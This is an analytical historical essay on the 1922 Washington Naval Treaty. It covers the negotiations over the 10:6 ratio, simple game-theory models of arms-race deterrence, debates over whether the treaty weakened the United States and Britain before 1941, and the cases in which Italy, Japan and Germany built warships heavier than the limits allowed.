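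In 1919 the British government told its armed forces to budget on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. Under this Ten Year Rule, Costlow writes, Parliament and the financial departments severely cut the navy's shipbuilding and personnel. The economy then shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, a fall Britain did not see again until 2020. Newspapers that usually supported naval spending campaigned against new battleships. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, privately believed that the age of the capital ship was over, although his naval ministers told the House of Commons otherwise. Britain also owed the United States a large war debt, and Lloyd George feared that Washington would demand harsher repayment terms if the two countries began a naval race.

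The United States could afford to build warships, but political support for doing so was uncertain. Senator William Borah of Idaho proposed a resolution asking the president to negotiate naval cuts with Britain and Japan, and Congress adopted it by a large majority. In his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, the historian Thomas Buckley writes that President Warren Harding's administration seriously doubted that Congress would pay to finish the ships under construction, let alone the smaller vessels needed to support them. Congress was more interested in paying off the national debt. Buckley thinks the country could have spent at least 100 million dollars a year more on the navy than the roughly 350 million it did spend in the 1920s.

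The United States had already spent at least $330 million on its unfinished capital ships, nearly a full year's naval budget at the rate of the 1920s. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* estimates that scrapping them saved hundreds of millions more. Salmond estimates that Britain's four planned ships would have cost about £40 million. The ships would also have needed crews, fuel and docks. Jellicoe wanted a British fleet of sixteen capital ships in the Pacific and estimated that it would cost £14 million a year to run.

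The first two rows of this table give estimates for 1928 if all three countries had finished their programmes. The tonnage estimate is from Buckley. The count of modern ships comes from the British Admiralty's projection, which Maurer cites, and treats the eight-eight plan as sixteen ships.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital ships, by tonnage | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Modern capital ships, by number | 10 (24 ships) | 5.4 (13 ships) | 6.7 (16 ships) |
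| Treaty ceilings, by tonnage | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Japan's planned fleet would have been far above the treaty ratio of 60 per cent of the American fleet by tonnage, and somewhat above it in modern ships. The ratio therefore did not reflect the governments' building plans. It makes more sense as a judgement about which of them could afford to keep building, and Katō had already concluded that Japan could not.

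### The bargaining over 10:7 and 10:6

In July 1921 a committee of the Japanese navy reaffirmed that Japan absolutely required at least 70 per cent of American strength. Katō ignored the resolution because he wanted a free hand. Prime Minister Hara had chosen him to lead the delegation because he thought only an admiral of Katō's standing could restrain the navy. In his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, Asada recounts the negotiation that followed.

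Hughes's opening offer of 10:10:6 dumbfounded Katō, but he decided at once that Japan had to accept it. He reasoned that a country's armaments could not exceed what its industry and trade would support, and that diplomacy to avoid war with the United States was the essence of national defence.

Katō Tomosaburō's delegation still asked for a 10:7 ratio. American officials replied that 10:6 was unalterable and implied that the conference might collapse if Japan insisted. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, opposed any compromise. Without telling Katō Tomosaburō, his superior, he ordered the telegraph officer to send his objections to the Naval General Staff in Tokyo. Katō Tomosaburō had already used a private channel to the Vice-Minister of the Navy, Ide Kenji, through which he won approval from the government and Admiral Tōgō, the navy's most revered figure, to accept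 60 per cent.

The reply from the naval authorities in Tokyo, which Costlow quotes from Asada's later book, is the best piece of evidence for his account. They still called 70 per cent absolutely necessary. But they thought a fiercer building race would follow if the conference broke up over it, and they wrote: "It is obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically." They therefore accepted a lower figure as unavoidable, without changing their view of what Japan needed in a war.

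Hughes agreed in return to freeze Pacific bases because he believed Congress would never pay for major ones in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime, and The National Interest judges he was right. Both sides therefore gave up things they were unlikely to fund. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, from a Japanese official archive, lists the financial burden and cooperation with the United States as Katō's reasons for agreeing in principle.

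Katō also told colleagues that because Japan was so much weaker than Britain and the United States, it would gain by holding them to a 10:10:6 ratio. In an open race, the Americans could have built far more than ten ships for every six Japan built.

### The telegrams that Hughes read

During the conference, a code-breaking office funded jointly by the State Department and the army supplied Hughes with deciphered telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. Herbert Yardley, who headed the office, made its work public in *The American Black Chamber* (1931). By the U.S. Army's count, his staff deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages from the participating delegations over a few months.

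Popular histories have given these telegrams much of the credit for the American success. Ladislas Farago's *The Broken Seal* (1967) implies that Hughes's tactics depended on them, and Ronald Lewin's *The American Magic* (1982) portrays him as a negotiator who knew the Japanese position and only had to wait for Japan to give in. Markle's master's thesis, *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (1985), is more cautious. The messages were between one day and two weeks old when they reached Hughes. He learned from them which ratios Japan would consider, but his position hardly changed from the opening day, so Markle concludes that they mostly confirmed decisions he had already made.

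That is probably right about the ratio, which Hughes announced before the bargaining over it began. But the previous summer Yardley's office had read Japanese messages that indicated a willingness to compromise, and these may have made Hughes more confident in demanding so much. Either way, the telegrams can only have influenced how long he held out. Japan gave way because of its financial weakness, which Katō had admitted to the Diet more than two years earlier.

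### The threat of a renewed race

The treaty had no penalty clause, but if Costlow is right that governments signed because they feared losing a race, the same fear could have discouraged violations, because a country that broke the limits risked restarting that race. A month before the conference, Harding told a friendly journalist that he would first talk sweetly to the other powers, but "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it".

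A repeated game, in which the same parties repeatedly face the same choice, shows when such a threat is enough. In each period a government can hold back or build. If both hold back, each receives *R*. If one builds while the other complies with the agreement, the cheat receives the larger amount *T*. If both build, each receives only *P*. Suppose the victim takes *n* periods to respond, after which both sides build forever. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives the next period relative to the present one.

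A government that always complies receives *R* in every period, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). A cheat receives *T* for *n* periods and *P* from then on, which adds up to [*T*(1 − δⁿ) + δⁿ*P*]/(1 − δ). Restraint pays if the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

δⁿ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the victim responds after one period, δ must be at least 0.5, so even a government that values next year half as much as this year should comply. If the victim takes three periods to respond, δ must be at least the cube root of 0.5, about 0.79.

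Under the treaty's three-year building schedule, *n* = 3 roughly describes a victim who discovers an illegal battleship only when it is finished and then has to build a match. A victim who noticed when construction began could finish its own ship almost as soon, so the cheat would gain very little. The threat of an arms race therefore worked well for battleships, which were slow to build and hard to hide.

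The two sides did not have equal prospects in a race, and the victim might never respond. If it responds with probability *q*, the condition becomes *q*δⁿ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). The table keeps *T* = 5 and *R* = 3 and changes the other assumptions. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Government deciding whether to cheat | *P* | *q* | Lowest δ, *n* = 1 | Lowest δ, *n* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
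| Expects an even race | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Expects to lose the race | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Expects to win the race | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Expects an even race, but doubts that the rival will answer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

A country that expects to lose a race has the strongest reason to comply, as Costlow argues of Japan and Britain. The threat of a race was weakest against the United States, the likely winner, where the reluctance of Congress accounted for much of the restraint. The last row shows that, with these payoffs, the threat will not restrain a government that thinks its rival is less than 50 per cent likely to respond, however much that government values the future.

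Costlow argues both that Congress did not want to pay for a naval race and that other governments feared one. These claims are in tension, because the American threat would have had no force if those governments had been certain that Congress would refuse to pay. Harding's opening offer to stop building helped to resolve this tension by making it more likely that the United States would build if the others rejected the offer. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, a member of the American delegation, wrote in his diary that he did not for a moment believe Britain or Japan would accept it. But a refusal would have put the blame on them, and Harding expected Congress to support his building plans if they refused.

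British and Japanese leaders took the danger seriously. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) cites both Katō and Austen Chamberlain, the British finance minister, as evidence of this. Chamberlain had little doubt that the United States would use its superior resources to outstrip Britain in a naval race. Lloyd George told colleagues that a decision to compete would be the biggest they had taken since 1914.

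The fear did not last. By the 1930s, as Maurer and Maurer recount, Japan's naval leaders argued that American wealth would matter little if American politicians lacked the will to use it. Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) gives them some support. In a passage Costlow quotes, Kaufman finds that American naval building failed to keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938, and that one country's building did not necessarily provoke a specific or immediate reaction from others. Costlow, drawing on Kaufman, adds that Congress held back partly because it expected later agreements to limit or scrap any new ships. The first treaty's success thus weakened the threat of American shipbuilding that supported it.

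### Whether the treaty changed anything

If all three governments had already decided to stop, they may not have needed a treaty. The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz argued in *Calculated Risks* (1987) that domestic politics ruled out heavy spending on battleships in any case, so the treaty "may have been, in reality, irrelevant". Maurer answers him in the last chapter of Goldstein and Maurer.

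Maurer's best evidence is that Britain had already tried restraint without a treaty. At the end of the war it stopped work on three sister ships of the *Hood*. Lord Grey, Britain's ambassador in Washington in late 1919, expected the United States to follow a moderate British example, but American construction continued. During the winter of 1920–21 the British government reluctantly concluded that it would have to compete, despite the Ten Year Rule, and by the following autumn it was preparing to build four capital ships. Japan's naval budget was also still high in 1921. All three governments wanted to spend less, but none had found a safe way to stop while the others were building.

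The participants also expected a much weaker agreement. The US Navy's senior advisers insisted on finishing the 1916 programme. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, assumed they would get their way, and his government was resigned to building between eight and twelve ships in response. Japanese planners considered reducing the eight-eight plan to eight battleships and four or six battlecruisers. Such an agreement would have suited the same budgets and shipyards nearly as well on paper, yet it would have allowed a large naval build-up. Financial pressure explains why the governments negotiated, but not why they agreed to scrap so much.

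Timing also mattered because ships became harder to give up as work on them continued. Japan showed this when it hurried to complete the *Mutsu* and then refused to scrap it. Maurer estimates that three more American battleships might have been finished within eighteen months. After another year of work, five others and two battlecruisers would probably have been more than half complete. Japan planned to finish the battleships *Tosa* and *Kaga* in 1922.

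Hughes named the ships to scrap, which made compliance easier to check. A promise to spend less would have led to arguments over budgets, exchange rates and delayed projects, but an observer could see whether a country had scrapped a particular ship. In the repeated game, the lists shortened the time before others could respond to a breach. Each finance ministry also knew from the ceilings and the building holiday how many capital ships its rivals could have for the next ten years. The Ten Year Rule could not give Britain this information, because it was only a British assumption and bound no other country.

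The treaty also helped political leaders answer critics at home. Beatty objected that a long break in building would ruin the shipyards Britain would need if it had to rearm. Lloyd George's government was willing to overrule the Admiralty and accept the American plan, and it could point out that the United States was stopping construction too. In Tokyo, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had become prime minister after Hara's assassination, told the Diet that the conference would allow lower military spending and leave "a little surplus for the future".

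Harding had even more to gain. According to Buckley, letting the shipbuilding programme lapse would have satisfied taxpayers but left Britain and Japan free to build. By offering to scrap ships that Congress might never have paid to finish, Harding obtained near-parity with Britain, a limit on Japan and the end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance.

The financial savings are harder to establish. Buckley notes that annual American naval spending stayed at around 350 million dollars through the 1920s. Some of the money that would have gone to battleships probably paid for two aircraft carriers and the growth of naval aviation. The United States also had to replace old battleships in the late 1930s at a slightly higher cost, though it got better ships for the money. A full account would include the expense of closing shipyards, losing skilled workers and later training new ones, and Buckley knew of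 no historian who had worked it out. The treaty seems to have prevented a large increase in American naval spending but not to have reduced it much.

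## The view that the treaty weakened the countries that kept it

Critics of the Washington treaty argue that its savings on warships were a poor bargain because the agreement later collapsed and left the countries that kept it too weak. On their account, Britain and the United States stayed within the limits, neglected their fleets and hoped for further agreements, while Japan built almost everything it could. Japan then left the treaty and attacked both countries in December 1941, before they had caught up.

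The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* makes the broadest version of this argument. The free-market think tank published it in May 2026, the week before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The paper argues that naval competition continued under the treaty, but on terms that favoured whichever party was willing to leave. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and secretly broke. It concludes that the United States should talk to China about AI, set up crisis channels and develop voluntary norms, but accept no enforceable limits, partly because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage.

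John Maurer's argument is narrower than that of R Street, which objects to signing such a treaty at all. Maurer defends the 1922 treaty but criticizes how governments responded when it was failing in the 1930s. In Goldstein and Maurer, he writes that British and American leaders tried to prolong the system after Japan had turned against it, when they should have taken its collapse as a warning and rearmed. He calls this "a serious strategic blunder".

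### How a limit can restrain more than it forbids

Costlow's fifth lesson from the treaty is that the hope of further agreements can hold back even the building that the existing agreement allows. He thinks this hope made Congress reluctant to pay for ships. For Britain, he quotes a study by the historian Geoffrey Till, which found that such hopes made it "inexpedient for the Admiralty to ask for more carriers or aircraft".

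Two American episodes fit this pattern. In 1925 Congress considered modernising the older battleships. The treaty permitted some of this work, but according to *The Vinson Navy* (Enders, 1970), a doctoral thesis on American naval legislation, President Calvin Coolidge opposed it as contrary to the treaty and likely to start an arms race. The United States and Japan later modernised their battleships more than Britain did, and by the early 1930s many American officers thought their battle fleet was stronger than Britain's.

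The other episode began after the Geneva conference failed in 1927, when Coolidge asked Congress for 15 heavy cruisers, with a provision letting the United States suspend the programme if another conference met. Congress approved the ships in 1929. President Herbert Hoover then held up the first five, and the Navy League, which lobbied for a larger fleet, complained that other countries had not matched this friendly gesture. Both presidents were willing to delay ships in the hope of a new agreement.

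Japan gave two years' notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the ban on new battleships ended for every party on the same day, so the others had time to prepare. R Street incorrectly says that Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted construction.

The argument is stronger for the period after 1936. In the Second London Naval Treaty, the United States, Britain and France agreed to limit new battleships to 35,000 tons and new carriers to 23,000, and to build no heavy cruisers for six years. Japan accepted none of these limits. The treaty did not cap the size of any fleet, and its members could set aside parts of it if a country outside the treaty built too much. But they first had to notice that Japan was building too much and agree on a response, and a battleship then took three years or more to build. Maurer and Maurer add that even after Japan walked out of the London conference in January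 1936, President Franklin Roosevelt tried to draw it back by holding down American building.

### American and British building against the limits

The United States built far less than the other signatories. The table counts the warships that each country had laid down or paid for since the treaty. Walsh (1944), chairman of the Senate Naval Affairs Committee, quotes the 1929 figures from the Congressional Record in *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*. Enders gives the 1932 figures. The Navy Secretary's 1933 count appears in *The New Deal Yard, 1933-1937, Part 2*, BNY Labor History's account of the Brooklyn Navy Yard.

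| | Ships by January 1929 | Ships by late 1932 | Ships in 1933 count | Tons in 1933 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 40 | 74 | 330,890 |
| Britain | 74 | 148 | 168 | 520,845 |
| Japan | 125 | 164 | 188 | 483,262 |
| France | 119 | 196 | 200 | 508,330 |
| Italy | 82 | 140 | 147 | 298,971 |

Counting ships rather than tons exaggerates Japan's lead over the United States. In late 1932 the lead was about four to one in ships but only two to one in tons (410,000 to 197,000), because many of Japan's ships were small. The table also leaves out the many destroyers and submarines that the United States had completed between 1917 and 1922. These made new ones seem unnecessary until the early 1930s, when most of the older ships wore out at about the same time.

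The Brooklyn history, citing Kaufman, puts Japan's navy at 95 per cent of its treaty allowance in 1932 and the American navy at 65 per cent. If the limits had been 10:6 for every type of ship, the actual ratio would have been 6.5 to 5.7, or about 10:9. Japan had thus done better than the 10:7 ratio that Hughes refused it in 1921, mainly because the United States had not built up to its limit.

The treaty set maximums but no minimums, so it preserved the powers' relative standing only if each of them built to about the same share of its ceiling. Any ratio limit has this weakness. A 1938 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal for officers argued that the United States had accepted the ceiling but not the implied duty to build up to it, and had hoped that others would follow its example and disarm.

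The article also gave figures for how much of the treaty fleet the United States would have by June 1939. These count ships under construction but leave out those past the treaty's replacement age. The allowances include some extra tonnage under the 1930 treaty's escalator clause, which let a party exceed that treaty's limits once another had done so.

| | Treaty allowance (tons) | Built or funded (tons) | Share |
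|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 525,000 | 210,000 | 40% |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Cruisers | 343,770 | 330,770 | 96% |
| Destroyers | 190,550 | 139,970 | 73% |
| Submarines | 68,298 | 55,498 | 81% |
| Total | 1,262,618 | 871,238 | 69% |

Battleships account for 315,000 of the 391,380 missing tons, or about four-fifths. The treaties had forbidden replacing battleships until the end of 1936, so Congress was not to blame for most of this delay. But the old battleships were still in service, and the same ban had applied to Japan. The shortage of destroyers and submarines and the earlier shortage of cruisers were more clearly American choices. Between 1922 and 1930, when the treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, Congress authorised 23 and paid for 13.

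Britain does not fit the argument as well. By 1932 it had laid down or funded more new tonnage than Japan (472,000 tons). Its weakness was in battleships. When the building holiday ended, it had only three capital ships designed after Jutland.

### The Vinson acts

Carl Vinson, a Georgia congressman who became chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee in 1931, led the effort to rebuild the American fleet. In January 1932 he proposed 120 new ships over ten years. His committee approved the bill 17 to 2, but the leaders of his own party kept it from reaching the floor. In May the Senate voted 44 to 21 for a separate bill to build up to the treaty limits, but the House did not act on it. Roosevelt, elected that November, planned to cut $100 million a year from the navy's operating budget.

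Roosevelt first changed his mind because of unemployment rather than Japan. In June 1933 he used 238 million dollars of relief money to order 32 warships, partly to create work in the shipyards. The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 authorised the navy to build up to the limits of the 1922 and 1930 treaties and to replace ships as they aged. TIME reported that the Senate had passed the bill by 65 votes to 18, and that it covered 65 destroyers, 30 submarines and a carrier, costing between 750 million and one billion dollars over seven years.

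The act did not provide the money to build ships. Roosevelt (1934), in *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, stressed that it did not order a single ship and that the fleet would grow to treaty strength "and not beyond". He hoped the next conference would agree to further reductions. By June 1939 the act covered 141 ships, and Congress was on course to have funded 90 of them.

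Congress did not go beyond the old limits until May 1938, almost three and a half years after Japan gave notice. An act passed that month raised the authorised size of the fleet by about 23 per cent. A smaller act in June 1940 added 21 warships. The Two-Ocean Navy Act of July 1940, passed after Germany had defeated France, added about 70 per cent. By Walsh's account, the 1940 legislation roughly doubled the authorised fleet. Maurer bases his charge of slowness on this timetable. Most of the ships that Congress approved in 1940 would arrive in 1943 and 1944, so for several years Japan faced a rival that was certain to become much stronger but had not yet done so.

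### The closing window of 1941

A country may attack early if it expects its position to get worse. Suppose that a government values victory at *V*, expects a war to cost it *C*, and puts its chance of winning at *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later. If it waits, its rival can use its growing strength to demand concessions, so waiting is worth roughly *p*₂*V*. Fighting now is worth *p*₁*V* − *C*. War now therefore looks better if:

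(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*V* > *C*

A government may prefer to attack even when its odds of winning are poor, if it expects them to be much worse later. One that sees a 40 per cent chance of winning today and a 10 per cent chance in three years will do so if the harm from the war would be less than 30 per cent of the value of victory.

Japanese leaders reasoned in much the same way. A government paper of September 1941, which Costlow quotes, predicted that American naval power would surpass Japan's after the autumn of 1942, and that Japan would then be "forced to surrender to the United States and Great Britain without a fight".

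*Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, part of a postwar series on Japan's military planning, gives the Japanese navy's forecasts. Just before the war, the navy put its strength at about 70 per cent of the American total, or 75 per cent counting only ships fit for action. It expected that ratio to fall to about 50 per cent at best in 1943 and to 30 per cent or less in 1944. The United States had more than 1,900,000 tons of warships under construction or planned, against less than 320,000 in Japan. The forecast for aircraft was worse. Japan's navy expected to receive 4,000 planes in 1942, and it expected American factories to produce 47,900 for both services.

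The square law shows what these percentages meant to officers who thought in terms of fleet battles. The last column applies the American planners' rule that ten ships were worth about seven after crossing from Hawaii to Japan.

| | Japanese ships per ten American | Fighting strength, US to Japan | Fighting strength off Japan, US to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty ratio | 6 | 100:36 | 49:36 |
| 1941 | 7 | 100:49 | 49:49 |
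| 1943 (forecast) | 5 | 100:25 | 49:25 |
| 1944 (forecast) | 3 | 100:9 | 49:9 |

In 1941 Japan had roughly the 70 per cent that its navy had long wanted, but within three years its disadvantage near home would exceed five to one. If Japan waited, it would lose the ability to defend its own waters, as well as any chance to expand.

Admiral Nagano, the head of the Naval General Staff, told a council on 4 November that Japan had a good chance in the opening campaigns if war began in early December, but he could not say whether it would win a war that lasted several years. Navy Minister Shimada had similar doubts about the third year and after. Both men still preferred to fight a dangerous war immediately because they expected a later one to be worse.

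The window supports Maurer's argument about delay. If the United States had started its 1940 programme in 1935 or 1936, many of the ships would have been in service by 1941 and Japan would have had less to gain from haste. But Japan had other reasons for haste. General Sugiyama, the army's chief of staff, also pointed to growing American defences in the Philippines, closer cooperation among Japan's enemies, the danger of a second front against the Soviet Union, and the weather. The United States had also cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941. The naval forecast helps to explain why Japan attacked in December 1941, but not why it was already close to war.

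### Stimson and Krepon's reply

Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation at the London conference of 1930, rejected the claim that treaties had disarmed his country. In his 1948 memoir he blamed Congress and the president, backed by the public, for blocking new warships after 1930. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon takes up this defence in *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), noting that even in 1936, American building plans did not aim to reach the permitted strength until 1942.

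Stimson had a reputation to protect, because he had negotiated the 1930 treaty and served in the Hoover administration, which delayed the cruisers. But his basic point is hard to refute. A ceiling of 100 does not by itself keep a country at 65, and except in battleships, the United States could have built many more ships without breaking any promise.

The reply is weaker against Costlow, who blames hopes for the next agreement, not the limits themselves, for stopping Congress. It also does little to refute Maurer's argument, since slow rearmament was dangerous whoever caused it. The disagreement is about whether Congress and the presidents would have built more without the treaty.

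### The 1920s without a treaty

The British historian Corelli Barnett thought that Britain would have done better without the treaty. In a passage Maurer quotes, Barnett calls the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history". He argued that Britain could have renewed its alliance with Japan and built new capital ships. Maurer doubts that this would have made Britain safer. The United States might have completed its 1916 programme in response, and Britain would have had to pay for a race with the richest country in the world while already in debt to it.

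Whether the treaty weakened the United States depends on whether Congress would have paid for a larger fleet. Buckley estimates that if all three powers had finished their building programmes, Japan would have had nine tons of capital ships for every ten American tons in 1928. That would have been worse for the United States than the treaty ratio, and worse than its position when Japan attacked. To do better, the United States would have had to build beyond the 1916 programme or wait for Japan to run out of money.

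American yards built 450 merchant ships in 1920, more than any other country's. Japan's finances were already strained, and Takahashi wanted to move money from arms to infrastructure and education, according to The National Interest. In a determined naval race, Japan would probably have dropped out before it reached nine-tenths of American strength.

But little in the American record of the 1920s suggests such determination. The treaty allowed any number of cruisers, and Congress paid for few. Without the treaty, it would more likely have left the battleships unfinished, which Buckley thought would favour Britain and Japan. The main reason for doubt is that a growing Japanese battle fleet might have frightened Congress into spending more.

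Even an American victory in the race might not have helped much in 1941. The ships would have been close to twenty years old, and most would have been battleships, the type that Japan's aircraft sank at Pearl Harbor. The navy would probably have finished *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as battlecruisers instead of carriers.

### Why legislators refused ships

The best test of the two accounts is the reasons politicians gave at the time. If the treaty weakened the United States, opponents of new ships should have cited its limits or the next conference, and their resistance should have faded once the treaty expired in 1936. If cost and isolationism were responsible, Congress should have refused even the ships the treaty allowed, and kept refusing money after 1936.

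There is strong evidence that cost limited the US Navy throughout the 1920s. Andrew Mellon, the Treasury Secretary, preferred to cut taxes and repay debt. Edwin Denby, Harding's Navy Secretary, cut his officials' already reduced budget by another 45 per cent. The number of enlisted sailors fell from 113,000 to 86,000 in his first fiscal year, which ended before the treaty came into force. The public was not pressing for more ships either. Vinson counted 306 newspaper editorials in favour of abolishing battleships and 33 in favour of keeping them.

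Resistance in Congress also outlasted the treaty. Twenty-eight senators and 100 representatives voted in 1938 against the first expansion beyond the old limits. Opponents in the Senate asked for concrete evidence that the country was exposed to attack, and some wanted a balanced budget first. In February 1939 the House voted 205 to 168 to remove five million dollars for harbour works at Guam, although Article XIX had expired more than two years earlier and the navy insisted that it was not planning to fortify the island. Admiral William Leahy, the head of the navy, estimated that a secure base there would cost about 200 million dollars.

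Costlow's mechanism also has some support, though more from presidents than from Congress. Coolidge cited the treaty as a reason not to modernise battleships, Hoover delayed cruisers while he sought a new agreement, and Roosevelt still hoped for reductions in 1934. Walsh, who had been in the Senate for much of the period, believed that the idea of leading the world to disarmament by example had "lulled" the country to sleep. Counting the reasons that members of Congress gave each year in debates on naval spending would show how common this view was. On the present evidence, the treaty and the hopes it raised delayed battleships and some cruisers, while cost and isolationism explain most of the other shortages.

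The treaty also gave supporters of a larger navy a fleet size to aim for. The 1932 bills and the Vinson-Trammell Act all proposed the fleet that the United States was already allowed by treaty, which was easier to defend than a number chosen by admirals. Eighteen senators opposed building up to the treaty limits in 1934. When Vinson asked for more than the limits in 1938, 28 senators were opposed, although Japan had by then left the treaty system and invaded China.

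## How much cheating there was and whether it mattered

Some critics say that the countries that kept the treaty also faced rivals who were secretly breaking it. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a paper from the same institute as Costlow, extends this claim to arms control in general. It uses cases that include the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 to argue that the United States follows its agreements to the letter while its adversaries ignore them whenever they become inconvenient.

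Italy, Japan and Germany all built warships much heavier than they announced, and the United States interpreted some of the treaty's terms loosely. But no signatory built a battleship in secret.

### What each power had to report

The treaty required each power to tell the other four the standard displacement of any new capital ship or aircraft carrier, along with its length at the waterline, greatest width and mean draught (the depth of the hull below the surface). Each power had to report these figures when it laid the keel, at the start of construction, and again when the ship was finished.

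This rule left out cruisers, although the treaty capped them at 10,000 tons each. The 1930 treaty partly closed the gap by requiring similar details within a month of starting or finishing most smaller warships. The 1936 treaty required the details at least four months before the keel was laid, and added speed, engine power and guns, but not armour thickness.

Nobody checked these reports on the spot. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of agreements between the wars, found no sign that the negotiators of any of the naval treaties had considered an inspection body. Governments relied on naval attachés, officers posted to their embassies abroad. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Conclusion* also lists intelligence agencies, travelling businessmen, tourists and spies as sources.

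### Why a battleship was easy to count and hard to weigh

Capital ships were hard to build in secret. Each spent years in a shipyard, usually in a busy port, on a slipway hundreds of feet long. Thousands of people worked on it, a few specialised factories made its guns and armour, and in most countries a legislature approved the money. After Japan left the treaty, it screened the slipways where it built its largest battleships. Foreign navies still learned that big ships were under construction, but they underestimated their size.

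Weight was another matter. A floating ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside, and 35 cubic feet of sea water weigh about a ton. If *L*, *B* and *T* are the length, width and draught in feet, the displacement in tons is:

*W* = *C* × *L* × *B* × *T* / 35

*C* is the block coefficient, the share of a rectangular box measuring *L* by *B* by *T* that the hull fills. The treaty made governments report *L*, *B* and *T* but not *C*. Two hulls with the same reported measurements but coefficients of 0.50 and 0.55 would differ in weight by 10 per cent.

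The reported draught was also hard to verify, because it referred to a ship without fuel, and an outsider rarely knew how much fuel was on board. Military Wiki lists the Italian heavy cruiser *Gorizia* at 11,683 tons standard displacement and 14,301 tons at full load. If its outline at the waterline filled 70 per cent of a rectangle of the same length and width, about 68 tons would have pushed it an inch deeper. The 1,683 tons above the legal limit would then have added about 25 inches to its draught. Loading it fully would have added another 39, so an attaché on the quay could not tell an overweight cruiser from a legal one carrying plenty of oil.

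A dry dock solved most of this problem, because once the water was out, engineers could measure the hull's shape and calculate its displacement at any draught.

### Ships that broke the limits

In August 1936 an explosion of petrol vapour damaged the Italian heavy cruiser *Gorizia* off Tangier, and it went for repairs to the nearest large dockyard, the British base at Gibraltar. Dockyard staff there worked out that it was far heavier than the 10,000 tons Italy claimed. Italy had roughly kept to the limit with its first heavy cruisers, the *Trento* class of the mid-1920s, but had stopped trying by the time it built *Gorizia* and its sister ships. It then exceeded the 35,000-ton battleship limit with *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto*, laid down in 1934.

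The table compares announced and actual standard displacement. The actual figures are rounded, except for *Gorizia*'s, and naval reference works differ on some of them by a few hundred tons. *Yamato* has no announced figure because Japan was no longer obliged to give one.

| Ship and year laid down | Country | Announced (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gorizia*, 1930 | Italy | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17% | Breach |
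| *Mogami*, 1931 | Japan | 8,500 | 11,200 | 32% | Breach |
| *Littorio*, 1934 | Italy | 35,000 | 40,700 | 16% | Breach |
| *Scharnhorst*, 1935 | Germany | 26,000 | 32,000 | 23% | False report to Britain |
| *Bismarck*, 1936 | Germany | 35,000 | 41,000 | 17% | False report to Britain |
| *Lexington*, 1921 | United States | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% | Disputed reading |
| *Yamato*, 1937 | Japan | none | 63,000 | 80% over the old limit | Lawful |

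Major Jon Hoffman, who taught history at the US Naval Academy, wrote in 1991 that Japan understated the weight of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons. He thought this gave Japan larger ships but no extra ones, which is true of heavy cruisers because the 1930 treaty capped their number. But *Mogami* and its three sisters counted as light cruisers, which the treaty limited only by total tonnage. At the announced 8,500 tons each, the four ships used up 34,000 tons of Japan's allowance, but they actually weighed about 44,800 tons. The 10,800-ton difference was more than enough for another ship of the announced size.

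Some of *Mogami*'s extra weight was unplanned. The designers had put fifteen guns on a very light hull, and the navy had to strengthen the class after trials and a typhoon in 1935 exposed its weaknesses.

Germany was never a party to the 1922 treaty. Its June 1935 agreement with Britain allowed it 35 per cent of British tonnage, or about 184,000 tons of capital ships. Germany's four new battleships actually weighed about 146,000 tons together, and its three smaller armoured ships brought the total to roughly 180,000. Germany lied to Britain about the size of each ship but stayed within its overall share.

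Prosecutors at Nuremberg accused Germany of violating this agreement by building oversized capital ships and too many submarines. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study concluded that the evidence did not support the charges, and that the signatories of the naval treaties appeared to have honoured them. That conclusion is fair about the number of battleships the powers built, but the weights in the table contradict it about their size.

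### Ships that stretched the wording

The carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which the United States converted from unfinished battlecruisers, were each about 3,000 tons over the treaty's limit of 33,000. The Americans justified the excess by citing the clause that allowed up to 3,000 tons of added protection on old ships. That clause referred to reconstructing "retained" ships and equipping "existing tonnage", so applying it to ships that had never been finished was a generous reading. No other power made the same argument.

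Japan used the same clause to rebuild its battleship *Nagato* but went well beyond it, breaching the treaty on even the most generous reading. The treaty rated *Nagato* at 33,800 tons. When the navy finished rebuilding it in 1936, the ship displaced about 39,000 tons, an increase of some 5,000.

Britain and the United States had a longer quarrel over gun elevation. The treaty forbade changes to the "general type of mounting" of a battleship's main guns. American yards altered the mountings of older battleships, including *Nevada*, so that the guns could point higher and fire further. Britain protested that this broke the rule, but the United States held that a mounting that tilted further was still the same type.

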